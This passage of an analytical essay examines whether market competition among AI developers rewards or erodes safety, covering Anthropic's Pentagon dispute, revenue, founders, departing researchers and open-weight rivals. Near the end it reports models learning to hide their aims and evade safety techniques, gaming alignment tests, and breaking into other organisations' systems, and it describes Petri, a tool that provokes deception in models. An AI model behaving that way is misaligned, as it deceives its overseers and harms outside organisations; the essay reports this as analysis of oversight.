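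The appeals court's ruling keeps Claude out of Defense Department work but does not bar it from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

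The two rulings give different explanations for Anthropic's loss. The appeals court held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, which is how a constraint would ordinarily disadvantage a company. In Lin's view, much of the damage was punishment for speaking out, which a company could have avoided by saying less about the same restrictions.

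OpenAI's terms might help to settle this, but outsiders know too little about them. In July 2026 OpenAI said its military contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those limits sound much like Anthropic's. Critics of the February agreement thought it left the military broad freedom, including the freedom to spy on American citizens. OpenAI may have accepted weaker limits, or it may have accepted similar ones and the Pentagon trusted it not to enforce them by retraining a model.

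### What the refusal cost

The \$200 million contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. It equaled about eight days of revenue at the end of 2025 and little more than one day's by the summer of 2026. Government agencies provide less than 1 percent of the company's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

The indirect cost could be much larger. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has confirmed that estimate, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The company also told investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

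New customers more than replaced any who left. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store within days of the refusal. In March, Anthropic's share of business spending on AI rose from 24.4 to 30.6 percent and OpenAI's fell from 46 to 35 percent, according to figures from the payments company Ramp cited by aicentral. Admiration for the refusal may explain some of this. But revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had doubled since January, and most of its buyers probably cared more about how well it wrote software than about the refusal.

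Competition therefore selected against Anthropic in the small market for classified AI, but not in the much larger commercial market. A company that earned most of its income from the Pentagon would have had to give in or shrink.

A government can also harm a developer in ways a rival can't. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic switched them off for all customers to make sure it complied, and the department lifted the restrictions about two weeks later. Anthropic does not claim the restrictions were part of the military dispute, but it warned investors that it could face such restrictions again.

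### Founders who distrusted other developers

Several frontier developers exist because their founders did not trust someone else with the technology. Altman, Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared that Google would otherwise control advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) recounts that Amodei and six other OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic as a company that would put safety first. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, and founded xAI the same year.

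Some people entered the industry because they were worried about AI, although selective entry might be expected to keep such people out. To justify starting a company, each founder needed only to believe that it would be safer than the existing leader. But each new company also added a competitor, and in many of the models described earlier, more competitors lead to faster development and less safety. These sincere attempts to make AI safer could therefore have made the race more dangerous.

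Amodei argues that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. Nobody can check this without knowing how OpenAI and Google would have behaved if Anthropic did not exist. Anthropic's research and example may have made them more careful, but its products gave them a reason to hurry.

Someone who thinks nobody should build frontier AI is unlikely to found or run a company that builds it. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he has always believed it is possible. The leaders of even the most careful developer may therefore be more optimistic than the average expert.

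Companies founded for safety have also changed. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. It is now a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the public good against profit, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. xAI received an F for safety three years after its founder called for a pause.

Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid commercial pressure. Ilya Sutskever, who with Jan Leike had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, co-founded it in 2024 and said it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It therefore had no customers to lose, but also no revenue to pay for computing power. By April 2025 it had raised about \$3 billion, roughly a fiftieth of what Anthropic had raised by June 2026.

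### Researchers who left

Some safety researchers have left the frontier developers altogether. Mrinank Sharma quit Anthropic early in 2026 over concerns about the dangers of AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as losing allies who had helped to make it.

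Resignations can make a company less careful even if nobody who stays changes their mind. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 researchers would oppose a risky release, and 15 of them resign. Opponents then make up 18 percent of the remaining researchers, so the next risky release will meet less resistance. This selection happens inside a company, so it would not appear in any comparison of which companies survive.

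But people who leave can also speak more freely. Coxon's resignation message started a debate across the industry, and Amodei responded with his first essay calling for a slowdown. Others move to a company they consider safer, as Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. Such moves don't reduce the number of careful people in the industry. Nobody has published figures on whether safety-minded researchers leave frontier developers more often than their colleagues.

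### Chinese and open-weight developers

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai received poor safety grades, but they have not overtaken Anthropic or OpenAI. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was getting chips, not money. A careful Chinese developer would have faced the same shortage, so the three companies' position does not show that carelessness held them back.

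All three release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This can win users quickly and saves the developer the cost of running the model for everyone. It also makes some safety constraints impossible to keep, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw a dangerous model once people have copied it. France's Mistral also releases open models and can buy American chips. It came last in the Safety Index but has not reached the frontier either, so weak safeguards are not enough to put a company in front.

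A developer that trails the leaders can still influence them. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a six-week delay in training delayed the finished model equally, it would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. A short lead makes each extra week of caution harder to justify, even if the trailing company is unlikely to win.

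### The case for a race to the top

Amodei expects a "race to the top" in which customers and journalists, as well as the job candidates described earlier, push other companies towards responsible practices, and rivals adopt safety methods that a careful company publishes. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds dangerous AI.

Customers could put strong pressure on developers. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The Menlo survey partly credited Claude's success to its accuracy in work such as programming and legal drafting, where customers value predictable behaviour.

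The economist Will Rinehart goes further in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026). He argues that the rush to release better models has given companies a strong incentive to build tools for alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend. His main example is Petri, a tool in which one AI system holds realistic conversations with another and tries to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery. A third system scores the results. Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, said this gave his team a measure it could steadily improve. Misalignment scores fell sharply at Anthropic during 2025. Google and OpenAI also made progress, but xAI did not.

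A score can fall because models behave better or because they have become better at passing the test. Anthropic has told investors that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" as a result. Rinehart acknowledges that the trend may not continue as models become more capable.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three cases after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Judging by the scores, such failures may have become rarer, but a more capable model can do more damage each time it fails.

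### What customers can't see

Competition rewards the kinds of safety that customers notice, such as a coding assistant never deleting their files. But most customers will never see a safeguard against biological weapons stop a dangerous request, while they do notice when it blocks a harmless one.

Suppose that Ash, the careful developer in the earlier examples, has \$100 million to spend. It could halve its model's everyday mistakes, which customers would notice within weeks, or halve a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the model helps cause a catastrophe. The second choice would prevent one catastrophe every 2,000 years on average, so customers could not tell from experience whether Ash had reduced the risk. That could still be the better use of the money if the catastrophe would kill millions of people.

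Insurers could charge careless companies more for such risks, but their premiums may not reflect the full harm a catastrophic AI accident could cause. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover that harm, and an insurer that would pay for only a small part of the damage has little reason to charge for the rest.

A race to the top can also be slow. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after the first version of Anthropic's. When one careless developer can harm everyone, the danger depends heavily on the last company to improve, so it is not enough for most companies to do so. Companies can also copy the visible part of a practice without taking much more care. xAI has a safety framework but still failed the Safety Index.
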